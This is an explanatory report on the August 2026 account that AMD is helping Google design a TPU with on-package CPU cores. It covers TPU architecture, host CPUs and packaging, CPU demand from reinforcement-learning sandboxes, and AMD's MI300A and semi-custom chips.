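# The August 2026 report that AMD is helping Google design a TPU with CPU cores on the package

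## Background: what a TPU is and who does what in designing one

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware and the trade site Network World reported that the chip company AMD is helping Google design a future Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), possibly one with general-purpose CPU cores in the same package as the AI circuitry (Tom's Hardware, *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*; Patrizio, 2026, *Reports*). The story comes from a leaked client note by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and neither AMD nor Google has confirmed it.

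A TPU is Google's own accelerator, a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor. Google began the project in late 2013 and announced the first TPU in May 2016. It now trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, and rents the chips to other companies through its cloud service. The TPU is the best-known custom AI chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). These accelerators are designed for one customer's needs, unlike the standard graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell to everyone.

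### What a TPU does

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ multiplications and additions, but the inputs and the result contain only 3n² numbers. When n is 1,000, that is two billion operations on three million numbers. Each number is used in hundreds of operations, so a chip gains a great deal if it can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as the reason TPUs are so powerful.

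An ordinary CPU makes poor use of the opportunity. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a page of documentation, describes a CPU as loading values from memory, calculating, and storing the result, over and over. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units and so does thousands of these calculations at once, but each unit still reads its inputs from nearby storage and writes its intermediate results back. (Both descriptions are simplified. CPUs keep recent data in caches, and GPUs have contained matrix units of their own for years.)

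The TPU's matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of small circuits, or cells, that multiply and add. The chip first loads one matrix into the grid, one number per cell, then feeds the other matrix in from the side. Each cell multiplies its two numbers, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the bottom, without any intermediate sums going back to memory. Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's lead architects, explained the benefit in terms of energy in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*. When a CPU multiplies matrices, most of the energy goes to control circuits and moving data in and out of storage, and very little to the arithmetic. A 256 by 256 array reuses each fetched number more than a hundred times, which cuts that overhead by more than a factor of ten.

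The design has lasted. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, found that the 2017 block diagram still holds for every training TPU up to Ironwood, the seventh-generation chip of 2025. They also note that most other accelerators have since adopted systolic arrays. Besides its matrix units, an Ironwood chip has:

- vector units for the arithmetic that is not matrix multiplication, and small scalar units that issue instructions and compute addresses;
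- 128 MiB of on-chip memory, small but very fast;
- 192 GiB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is memory stacked in layers and placed beside the compute silicon, and which delivers about 7,300 gigabytes a second;
- six direct links to neighbouring TPUs, at 100 gigabytes a second each way, through which up to 9,216 chips work as one machine.

Bandwidth falls at each step away from the matrix unit. How To Scale Your Model says on-chip memory has about 22 times the bandwidth of HBM, and the links between chips are slower than HBM. Much of the skill in programming a TPU is in keeping data close to the matrix unit.

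A TPU cannot run ordinary software such as an operating system, a database or a web browser, because its scalar units are too specialised. According to Google Cloud's documentation, TPUs can't run word processors or execute bank transactions. So every TPU needs a general-purpose processor nearby.

### The host CPU and its cable

That processor is the host CPU. It runs the user's program in a Linux virtual machine, and the program launches work on the TPUs. The host fetches training data from storage over the data centre's network, prepares it, and streams it into a queue. The TPU loads the data from the queue into its HBM, does the computation, and puts the results in another queue for the host to collect. The host's main memory can also hold data that does not fit in HBM.

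In Ironwood systems, one host serves four TPUs. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, a virtual machine with four TPUs has 224 virtual CPUs and 960 GB of ordinary memory. A full installation of 9,216 TPUs therefore has 2,304 hosts. Jouppi and colleagues regard these hosts, not the TPUs, as the main threat to keeping the whole installation running.

The host and the accelerator are separate pieces of equipment. The slides in *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) show host trays and TPU trays in the same rack, with PCIe cables among the parts. PCIe is the standard connection for plugging a graphics card or a disk into a computer. In *Ironwood*, their Hot Chips presentation, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) said that each Ironwood chip has its own sixteen-lane, fifth-generation PCIe connection to the host.

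This connection is slow compared with everything else in the system. On TPU v4, from 2021, it carried 16 gigabytes a second each way, while the HBM delivered 1,200, or 75 times as much. A link of the type Ironwood uses carries about 63 gigabytes a second each way, while Ironwood's HBM delivers 7,300, more than 100 times as much.

Google has mostly dealt with this by keeping heavy traffic off the cable. TPUs exchange data over their own links without involving the hosts. In TPU 8t, one of two chips Google announced in April 2026, data can also move between storage and the TPU without passing through the host CPU (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). That helps when a TPU needs data in bulk, but not when the model and ordinary software have to take turns.

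Both of the April 2026 chips use Axion, an Arm-based CPU that Google designed itself, as their host. Patrizio's article describes the hosts as standard x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, but that was true only up to Ironwood.

### Dies and packages

The reported chip would put CPU cores on the TPU's side of that cable, inside the package. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart, and each piece is a die. The package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to each other and to the circuit board, so that the whole works as a single component. When a product combines several dies, engineers often call them chiplets.

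Chip companies use several dies because one can only be so large. The machines that print circuits expose an area of about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and designers of AI chips want more silicon than that. They therefore divide the design into parts and rejoin them in the package, a trend that Electronic Design has described across the industry. There are three main ways to rejoin them:

- Side by side. The dies sit on a thin sheet of silicon, an interposer, that carries the wiring between them. The industry's name for this is 2.5D packaging, and the version from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, is CoWoS.
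- By bridge. Small slivers of silicon in the base of the package connect the edges of neighbouring dies, so that no full sheet is necessary. Intel's method is EMIB, and EMIB-T is a newer form of it.
- Stacked. One die goes directly on top of another, with connections running straight up and down. TSMC's method is SoIC, which AMD uses in its own products.

A design can stack some parts and place others side by side. Broadcom, which designs custom chips for other companies, has announced an accelerator platform whose lead product combines four compute dies, one input/output die and six HBM modules in this way. The stacking is probably Broadcom's own version of SoIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*.

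Ironwood is a good example of a modern AI package. Two compute dies sit in the centre, with four eight-layer stacks of HBM on each side of the pair. Each compute die has its own half of the HBM, and the connection between the two dies is six times as fast as a link to a neighbouring TPU along one axis. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* interpreted three smaller dies along the top edge in Google's photograph as input/output dies. Google's later Hot Chips diagram does show separate chiplets for the high-speed links.

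That package has no host CPU. The reported hybrid TPU would add CPU cores to it, either on another die or as part of an existing one. *Data Center Solutions*, a sales page from MediaTek, another designer of custom chips, already lists CPUs among the parts the company can combine with accelerators and HBM in one package.

### Who does what

A chip passes through many hands before it reaches a data centre, and the division of labour is negotiable.

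| Stage | The work | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Deciding which units the chip has, how large they are and how software controls them | The customer (here Google), or a design partner on its behalf |
| Logic design | Turning the architecture into an exact description of circuits | The customer or the partner, with ready-made blocks from other companies |
| Physical design | Placing and wiring the transistors to meet targets for speed, power and area | Often the partner; a customer with a large enough team |
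| Input/output circuits | Links to other chips, to HBM and between dies | Usually a specialist such as Broadcom or MediaTek |
| Memory purchase | Ordering HBM from the few companies that make it | The customer or the partner |
| Packaging | Designing the package and assembling the dies and memory in it | The partner or customer designs; TSMC, Intel or an assembly company builds |
| Manufacture | Printing the dies | A chip factory, mostly TSMC |

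The ready-made blocks in the table are called IP, short for intellectual property. An IP block can be a CPU core, a memory controller or a high-speed link. A company that owns a block can license it for use in someone else's chip or include it in a chip the company designs for a customer.

A design partner is a company that turns Google's architecture into something a factory can make, or supplies part of it. The partner's share of the work varies. MediaTek offers to design a customer's accelerator from scratch or to incorporate accelerator circuits that the customer has already designed. Google is the second kind of customer. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, writing as Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said that Google designed the 2026 chips together with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google's involvement also extends beyond the architecture. Jouppi's talk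 described the plan for the second TPU as joint design from the compiler, which translates programs for the chip, down to the physical layout.

Google Cloud writes that Google designed the TPU, while Tom's Hardware writes that Broadcom was the "actual silicon designer". These statements need not contradict each other, because they refer to different rows of the table.

The size of a contract is also a poor guide to who designed what, because it depends partly on who buys the memory. Marvell's *How do you get more data to the processor faster?* puts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at up to 40% of an accelerator's total cost and a quarter of its area. (Marvell was promoting its own custom HBM design, so it had a reason to emphasize how much money and space HBM takes.) Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, including $4,000 for memory. A partner that buys the memory and passes on the cost will bill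 at least $10,000, while a partner that leaves the memory to Google will bill at least $6,000 for the same engineering.

"AMD is helping to design a TPU" would be true if AMD licensed Google a CPU core and answered questions about it, supplied a finished CPU die for Google's package, or took the entire chip from architecture to factory. Tom's Hardware thought it unlikely that Google needs AMD for a conventional TPU, and suggested that AMD might have a narrower role, contributing CPU IP, programmable logic, interconnects or packaging know-how. This is the outlet's inference, but it fits how companies divide the work of designing a TPU.

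### Generation numbers and letters

Google numbers its TPUs by generation. The first was a plug-in PCIe card that could only do inference, which means running finished models. Training chips followed with v2 in 2017, v3 in 2018 and v4 in 2021. Google sold the fifth generation in two versions, the large v5p and the smaller v5e. The v5e has one core and is meant mainly for inference. The sixth generation is Trillium, or v6e, and the seventh is Ironwood, called TPU7x in technical documents.

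The eighth generation arrived in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. The 8t has more arithmetic power, with 12.6 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the lowest precision against the 8i's 10.1. The 8i has more memory, with 288 GB of HBM against 216 GB and three times as much memory on the chip itself. The letters indicate an emphasis, since Vahdat says both chips can run various workloads. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes the 8i as optimised for inference and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but it suits the 8i because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which is inference.

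By November 2026 Google had added two more members to the generation, which fit the scheme less neatly. TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package. TPU 8tx, despite the "t" in its name, is mainly for confidential inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that its hosts are AMD's EPYC server processors. These host CPUs are outside the TPU's package.

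Tom's Hardware extended the pattern to the tenth generation with a "v10i" and a "V10t", neither of which Google has announced. According to the same article, Google has already developed nine generations. That presumably includes one still in development, because Google's public range in November 2026 stopped at the eighth.

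## 2021 to 2026: why reinforcement learning needs more CPUs

In pre-training, where a language model learns to predict existing text, the host CPU can prepare the next batch of text while the accelerator works on the current one. The CPU's speed hardly matters as long as each batch is ready when the accelerator needs it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to score better. The training data don't exist until the model has produced them. If the task is to write code, producing the data includes running the code on a CPU.

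### One training step

Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs. Each task consists of a code repository, a description of a bug and a set of tests. Each attempt needs a sandbox, which is an isolated environment, in effect a small Linux computer, that already contains the repository and its tools. One training step then goes like this:

| Stage | What happens | Accelerator | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
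| Start | The bug description goes to the model, and a sandbox starts | Waits | Works |
| Generation | The model writes some reasoning and a command, such as one that runs a test | Works | Waits |
| Execution | The sandbox runs the command and returns the output | Waits | Works |
| Scoring | The tests run on the finished code, often in a fresh sandbox | Waits | Works |
| Update | The training program uses the scores to change the model's weights (its numerical parameters) | Works | Mostly waits |
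| Distribution | The new weights go to the accelerators that generate text | Waits for the weights | Mostly waits |

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation and execution typically alternate 30 to 50 times for a software task. One complete attempt, including all its commands, is called a rollout.

The table shows a single rollout. Real systems run hundreds or thousands at once, so an accelerator can work on one rollout while another's sandbox is busy. Some waiting remains, because many training methods run a group of rollouts on the same task and compare their scores. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group contributes nothing to training until its slowest rollout finishes.

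Gao and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology timed the whole loop for a model with 8 billion parameters on 32 GPUs. An average step took 366 seconds. Generating text took 54% of that, updating the model 23%, and starting sandboxes 15%. In about one step in ten, some sandboxes failed to start properly. Those steps averaged 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of their rollout time. The causes included congested networks and disks as well as busy processors, so extra CPU cores alone would not have solved the problem. The team largely fixed it by caching the sandboxes' disk images closer to the servers.

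### Two early solutions for TPUs

Google's researchers faced a simpler form of this problem years earlier, when most RL involved learning to play games. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues, 2021) described two systems that DeepMind built for TPUs.

The first, Anakin, runs the game on the TPU itself. The programmer has to write the game as pure functions in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. These functions take the current state and an action and return the new state and a reward, with no side effects. The compiler can then turn the game, the model and the learning rule into a single TPU program. The host CPU only launches the program, and no game data cross the cable between host and TPU. With small neural networks and simple grid-world games, Anakin ran 5 million game steps a second on the eight-core TPU that Google offered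 free through its Colab service.

The second system, Sebulba, handles games that nobody has written in JAX, such as Atari video games, which run on the host CPU. Sebulba uses some of the host's eight TPU cores to choose actions and the rest to learn. It gives each action-choosing core several CPU threads, each with its own batch of games, so the core stays busy choosing actions for one batch while the CPU advances another. Sebulba could train an agent on 200 million Atari frames in about an hour, for roughly $2.88.

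Sebulba needed many CPU cores. One machine in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) had 56 CPU cores for its eight TPU cores. Each TPU chip had two cores, so the machine had 14 CPU cores per TPU chip. Both designs are still used for small games. *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* (2026) includes an example that trains on a miniature version of Breakout with either design.

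Anakin's approach doesn't work for a code sandbox. A grid-world is a few arrays and some rules for changing them, while a sandbox has to run whatever command the model writes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, says that environments must run unmodified software, including package managers, build tools and browsers. These programs need an operating system, which a TPU can't run, so someone would have to rewrite them all as array arithmetic. That would be a lot of software to rewrite. In one week, one type of DeepSeek sandbox alone used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task-specific workspaces.

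Even if these programs were successfully rewritten for GPUs, they would probably run badly. *UniLab* (2026), a paper on training robots, notes that GPU programs work best when the computation is regular, dense and fixed in shape. The computation in a compiler or a browser is nearly the opposite, because what the program does next depends on what it has just read. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) compared 19 tools that agents use. Eleven ran more than five times as fast on a GPU, and the paper's examples of these are neural networks. Document parsers, log analysers and programs that call web services gained nothing. One tool ran at least twice as fast on the CPU, because 97.5% of its GPU time was spent moving data over PCIe.

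### How much time and energy CPUs take

The highest figures come from studies of running agents that were already trained, rather than of RL training. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured five kinds of agent on two machines. For an agent that searches a large document collection, CPU work accounted for up to 89% of the total time. For a coding agent, running code accounted for 25% to 38% of the time on a machine with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and up to 65% on one with a faster H200.

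The rise from 38% to 65% is mostly arithmetic. If generation takes 70 seconds and tools take 30, an accelerator twice as fast cuts the total to 65 seconds, and the tools' share goes from 30% to 46% although the CPU is doing exactly the same work. So each faster generation of accelerators makes the CPU look more like the bottleneck. (The two machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole difference. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs.)

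Raj and colleagues measured dynamic energy, the energy a machine uses beyond its idle consumption. The CPU used 61% of it for document search. For the coding agent, the CPU used 10% to 16% when the machine handled a few tasks at once, and 33% when it handled 128.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measured total power, on a server with two GPUs and two CPUs that ran one coding agent at a time. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the GPUs took 55.9% and the CPUs 23.7%. GPU power fell from about 800 watts to about 150 while tools ran, which shows how idle GPUs can be when they have only one rollout to work on. But the CPUs took almost the same share, 23.5%, when the model solved mathematics problems without tools. Most of the CPUs' share is therefore the power needed to keep two large CPUs switched on, so it is a poor measure of how much CPU work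 agents need.

In RL training for code, the sandbox's share of the time is usually smaller:

- Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ARL-Tangram*, found that coding rollouts at the Chinese company Xiaomi used their environments for 47% of the time on average, including the final scoring.
- Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, studied 122 production training runs at Amazon. In the runs they sampled, a rollout's sandbox spent 74% to 91% of its life waiting for the model, which leaves 9% to 26% for everything else. Scoring took place in separate sandboxes.
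- In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a standard container setup took 0.22 seconds per command, in rollouts that lasted about 252 seconds. Scoring took another 16 seconds.

A sandbox may use little CPU even while it is in use. A sample of Amazon's sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the CPU they had requested. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes averaged no more than 5% CPU use. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes added only 1.7% to 4.0% to the cost of the GPUs in three of Amazon's four groups of runs.

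RL needs many CPUs mainly because it runs many sandboxes, not because each one uses much CPU time. A single DeepSeek job may request 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 160 servers and 30,000 cores, has held about 380,000 at once. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training that model raised demand to millions. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the leaked note about AMD and Google, says RL and AI coding are the main drivers of what it calls soaring CPU demand.

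### How many cores per accelerator

The average number of CPU cores that an accelerator's rollouts keep busy is

cores = simultaneous rollouts × share of time in the sandbox × cores per active sandbox

As an illustration, take 64 simultaneous rollouts per accelerator, each of which spends 25% of its time in the sandbox and needs one core while it is there. The time share is near the top of Amazon's range. One core is roughly what Amazon provides, since its sandboxes normally get two virtual CPUs, and a virtual CPU is usually half a core. On average 16 sandboxes are active, so the accelerator needs 16 cores. Here is what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

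| Change | Cores per accelerator |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Time in the sandbox is 9%, the bottom of Amazon's range | 6 |
| Time in the sandbox is 47%, as at Xiaomi | 30 |
| Each sandbox keeps its core for the whole rollout | 64 |
| Each active sandbox needs four cores | 64 |
| Each accelerator has only 8 rollouts | 2 |

The answer ranges from 2 cores to 64, and all of these assumptions are plausible. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which trains agents to operate a desktop computer, fits 32 environments on a 128-core server, or four cores each. Some of Amazon's runs had 128 rollouts on 16 GPUs, or 8 per GPU, and *Li²SAO* (2026) ran 256 sandboxes on 64 GPUs, or 4 per GPU. In both cases only half of the GPUs were generating text, so the figures for those GPUs are 16 and 8. Ironwood's hosts have 56 virtual CPUs for each TPU, which is enough for the first case in the table but not for the cases that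 need 64 cores.

Sixteen cores is also only an average. If rollouts use their sandboxes independently of one another, the number of active sandboxes has a standard deviation of √(64 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 3.5. An accelerator with its own cores would need about 23 to have enough 98% of the time. A hundred accelerators sharing a pool would need about 1,675 cores, or 17 each, to have enough equally often, because they rarely all peak at once. Real demand is more uneven than this, especially at the start of a run. In one group of Amazon's runs, sandbox requests averaged 1.8 per second but once reached 132.

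Sharing is one argument for keeping CPUs in a common pool rather than tying them to particular accelerators, let alone putting them in the same package. Three months before the reports about Google, AMD made a similar case in *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), which says that agents create demand for entire new racks of CPU servers, not just for more CPUs in GPU servers. AMD wants to sell those racks, but distance does seem to add little delay in this kind of work. Gao and colleagues found that moving data between a separate CPU cluster and the model took an average of 0.02 seconds per call.

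*WebGym* (2026) reports that rollouts in a browser-based system became faster with more CPUs, up to about 128. Beyond that, the three servers of H100 GPUs were the limit, and additional CPUs barely increased the speed.

Memory may run out before cores do. At Amazon's usual 8 GiB per sandbox, 64 sandboxes reserve 512 GiB, well over twice the HBM of an Ironwood chip. One type of Amazon server has enough CPU for 46 such sandboxes but memory for only 21. Most of the reserved memory is idle too (the sampled sandboxes used 1.9% of it on average), but it is riskier to share than CPU time, because running out of memory stops new sandboxes from starting, while a shortage of cores slows everything down.

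### Waiting less without new chips

Software can recover much of the lost time. The oldest method, used by Sebulba, is to give the accelerator other rollouts to work on while a sandbox is busy. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) does this for language models that use tools. The method uses more accelerator memory because each paused rollout leaves behind a KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let the model avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. When too many rollouts are in progress, their caches push each other out of HBM and the accelerator has to recompute them. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a coding workload, where the cache was nearly full all the time but seldom held the data the model needed next.

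A bigger change is to make the training asynchronous. In synchronous training, every rollout in a batch must finish before the system can update the model. The wait can be long, because the longest response in a batch may be tens of times the length of the median one, according to a measurement that *WAR* (2026) cites. Asynchronous systems start new rollouts without waiting for the old ones to finish, while separate accelerators update the model. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compared the two methods with matched settings and found that in 7.5 hours, synchronous training completed three steps and asynchronous training completed seven.

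The drawback is stale data. Some rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one being trained, so they don't fully reflect how the current model behaves. Gao and colleagues varied how many updates old a rollout could be. Raising the limit from one to as many as six made steps at most 1.22 times as fast, and even a limit of two slightly slowed the model's later progress towards a target score, so they settled on a limit of one. *GLM-5* (2026) used fully asynchronous training for a large commercial model, and had to add a correction that limits the influence of text to which the old and new versions give very different probabilities.

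Asynchronous training also takes more hardware, because generation and updating each need their own accelerators. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a compromise in which the two alternate on the same GPUs without waiting for the slowest rollout. This approach was about twice as fast as synchronous training.

Other remedies deal with the sandboxes:

- **Share the cores.** Xiao and colleagues release a sandbox's cores after each command and lend them to other rollouts. This saved up to 71.2% of the resources outside the training cluster, and made training steps up to 1.5 times as fast. DeepSeek puts as many as 3,200 containers on one server. Crowding slows urgent tasks, though. In DeepSeek's tests, interference on shared cores added 45.2% to their response time, which better scheduling reduced to 17.3%.
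- **Start sandboxes early.** Yan and colleagues kept scoring sandboxes ready in advance, which cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. The total CPU time that sandboxes reserved rose to 2.46 times its former level, and the experiment showed no clear speed-up in training after the first step.
- **Start more rollouts than necessary.** Gao and colleagues stop the stragglers once they have enough finished rollouts. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast, but it throws away work, and could tilt the training data towards tasks that finish quickly.
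- **Cut the delay per command.** Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that an extra tenth of a second per command adds 4,167 hours of machine time over a million rollouts of 150 commands each. They work for Daytona, a sandbox company. The hours are also spread over many machines, so the delay to training is far shorter.

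The accelerators that update the model still spend a lot of time waiting. In an asynchronous production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that these accelerators were idle for up to 62% of a step. Much of this time is spent waiting for other accelerators to generate text. In *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the time even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates. Yan and colleagues traced the delays at Amazon by identifying the rollout that ended each wait and what it had been doing. Starting its sandbox accounted for at most 0.9% of the step. Running the tests accounted for 8% to 11% when the system ran one set, and 38% when it ran two.

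## AMD up to July 2026: combined processors and chips made for single customers

AMD's Instinct MI300A, launched in December 2023, combines CPU cores, accelerator dies and HBM in one package. It is the nearest existing design to the reported hybrid TPU. AMD calls it an APU (accelerated processing unit), its term for a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. The MI300A went into one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but AMD's main AI accelerators had no CPU cores then and have had none since.

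### Inside the MI300A

HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal* counts 13 chiplets in the package, excluding memory. Most of the figures below come from the chip's data sheet (AMD, 2025). A compute unit is roughly the GPU equivalent of a CPU core.

| Part | Number | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| CPU die | 3 | 8 "Zen 4" cores each, 24 in total |
| Accelerator die | 6 | 38 active compute units each, 228 in total |
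| Input/output die | 4 | A 256 MB cache, the connections to memory and the outside, and the wiring between the other dies |
| HBM3 stack | 8 | 128 GB in total, at up to 5.3 terabytes a second |

*Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision*, by the AMD engineers Smith, Loh and colleagues (2024), describes how these parts fit together. The input/output dies and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer. One input/output die has all three CPU dies stacked on top of it, and each of the other three has two accelerator dies. TSMC's SoIC process fuses the metal pads on the upper and lower dies without solder. The pads are 9 micrometres apart, so a small area can hold many connections.

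Data moves much faster through these connections than through a cable. The MI300X, a sister chip, uses the same input/output dies. According to slides from AMD (2024), the interface between an accelerator die and the die below it carries 2.1 terabytes a second, and the chip's PCIe connection to a host carries 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The links between the input/output dies carry several terabytes a second in total. They use 0.4 milliwatts per gigabit a second, or about 3.2 watts per terabyte a second.

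The CPU and GPU also share one memory. On an ordinary server, a program that uses both has to:

1. reserve space in the CPU's memory and again in the GPU's;
2. have the CPU prepare the data in its own memory;
3. copy the data to the GPU over PCIe;
4. run the GPU's part of the job;
5. copy the results back.

On the MI300A, a program reserves memory once, and the CPU and GPU both read and write the same data without copying it. The hardware keeps the caches consistent, so neither processor works on outdated data. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, the GPU sets a flag as it completes each result, and the CPU starts on that result while the GPU is still calculating the others.

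Nvidia's Grace Hopper also pairs a CPU with a GPU, but it has two physical memories, joined by a fast link that keeps them consistent, according to *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025). The MI300A's processors share both the HBM and a 256 MB cache, which has about three times the HBM's peak bandwidth, according to *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (2025).

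It is harder to say how much time this saves. Smith and colleagues ran OpenFOAM, a fluid simulation that normally moves a lot of data between CPU and GPU, 2.75 times as fast on the MI300A as on AMD's previous accelerator, the MI250X. But the MI300A also has 70% more memory bandwidth and more computing power, so avoiding copies can explain only part of the gain.

For RL, the MI300A would run short of memory before it ran short of cores. Its 24 cores would cover most peaks in the earlier example of 64 simultaneous coding rollouts, but sandboxes of Amazon's usual size would reserve four times its memory, which also has to hold the model. In a white paper on the design, AMD presents the absence of ordinary memory modules as an advantage because it saves power and space, but it would be a drawback for sandboxes.

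### What AMD could reuse

The MI300A's CPU die is nearly the same as the one in AMD's EPYC server processors. Smith and colleagues fitted the stacking connections into empty areas of the existing layout and added a simple switch between these and the die's normal connections. The same die can therefore go into either product.

AMD had considered reusing its server input/output die in an earlier APU, intended for Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach a billion billion calculations a second, but the design didn't work. The die would have placed the two halves of the GPU too far apart, and its links were sized for ordinary memory, which is much slower than HBM. A request from the CPU to the HBM would have needed two hops between dies, and the reply another two. Frontier used separate CPUs and GPUs instead, and AMD designed a new input/output die for the MI300A.

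If this experience carries over to a TPU, AMD could supply an existing CPU die with fairly small changes, but Google would need to design the package around it from the start. The die connected to the CPU die would need matching connections in the right places, power for the cores, and enough memory bandwidth.

### Why AMD's later AI chips have no CPU cores

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the MI300A in El Capitan, a supercomputer for scientific simulation. An APU suits simulations because some of their code is too irregular for a GPU but works on the same data as the code the GPU runs.

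For AI, AMD made the MI300X, which has two more accelerator dies in place of the MI300A's three CPU dies. This gives it 304 compute units, so the MI300A has 25% less GPU computing power. The MI300X also has 192 GB of HBM, but that comes from taller memory stacks, not from removing the CPU. Smith and colleagues justify the swap by what large language models need: a lot of arithmetic to process a prompt, memory bandwidth to generate text, and a lot of memory to hold the model. CPU cores add none of these. But they were considering a model that answers prompts, not one that runs software between its answers.

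The APU also complicated the design of the version without CPU cores. In Chips and Cheese's 2025 interview *AMD's Freshly-baked MI350*, Alan Smith, AMD's chief architect for these chips, explained that the APU's six accelerator dies had to be powerful enough for a supercomputer, so AMD enabled 38 compute units on each. The MI350 series of 2025 had no APU version, and AMD chose 32 units per die because AI matrices usually have dimensions that are powers of two and divide evenly among 32 units. For example, a job split into 64 equal tiles takes two rounds on either 32 or 38 units, but 12 of the 38 are idle in the second round.

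Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* reported that there would be no APU in that generation. According to TechRadar's *AMD unveils puzzling new MI355X AI GPU* (2025), AMD said it chose GPU-only chips because they suit modular deployment and allow more flexible rack designs. Customers who buy CPUs and GPUs separately can change the ratio between them, which they can't do when both are in the same package.

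AMD kept to this approach in 2026. Its MI455X has 432 GB of HBM and no CPU cores, and connects to a separate EPYC processor through a link that gives the CPU consistent access to the GPU's memory. AMD lists the link's speed as 256 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, twice that of the fifth-generation PCIe link on the MI300X. But the HBM now delivers 23.3 terabytes a second, about 180 times what the link carries in one direction. This gap is even wider than the one between Ironwood's HBM and its PCIe cable.

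Even AMD's next supercomputer chip, the MI430X, has no CPU cores. heise online's *Back to basics* lists three planned machines, in Germany, France and the United States, that will combine it with separate EPYC processors. In August 2026, GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* reported that AMD's 2027 platform would again use separate GPUs and CPUs. AMD knows how to build a hybrid chip but has repeatedly decided against one for its own AI customers. Google might decide differently, since it designs its own racks and knows which models it will run on them.

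### Console processors

AMD has made chips for single customers for years, mostly for game consoles. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists Sony's PlayStation 5 and PlayStation 5 Pro, Microsoft's Xbox Series X and S, and Valve's Steam Deck OLED as products that use them. AMD calls these chips semi-custom because it builds them largely from circuits it already has.

The console maker sets the requirements, such as performance, power use, cost and any special features. AMD designs the chip around its own CPU and GPU blocks and has a manufacturer such as TSMC make it. The customer typically pays engineering fees during development and then pays for each finished chip. AMD keeps the rights to its CPU and GPU designs and can use them in other products, but it sells the finished chip only to that customer.

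AMD's gaming revenue was $3.9 billion in 2025, or 11% of the company's total. That figure includes graphics cards for PCs, so the console business is smaller. AMD also reports semi-custom work in its embedded division, which sells chips for cars, factories and communications equipment.

The main console processors also combine CPU cores and a GPU that share memory, so AMD has made hybrid chips in very large numbers, but it designed both halves itself. In a hybrid TPU, AMD's engineers would have to connect their circuits to an accelerator whose architecture Google controls.

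### What AMD said about custom AI chips in 2025

In November 2025 the research firm Bernstein argued that the TPU's success was slightly bad news for AMD. *Google's TPU success raises questions for AMD stock, says Bernstein* (2025) explains that AMD had told investors it would become the main alternative to Nvidia, and had tied itself closely to OpenAI. Google threatened both positions, because its Gemini models might overtake ChatGPT, and other AI companies, possibly including Meta, might buy TPUs instead of AMD's GPUs. Bernstein called the TPU the only custom chip programme that had really succeeded at scale. It also thought computing power was scarce enough for both GPUs and custom chips to grow.

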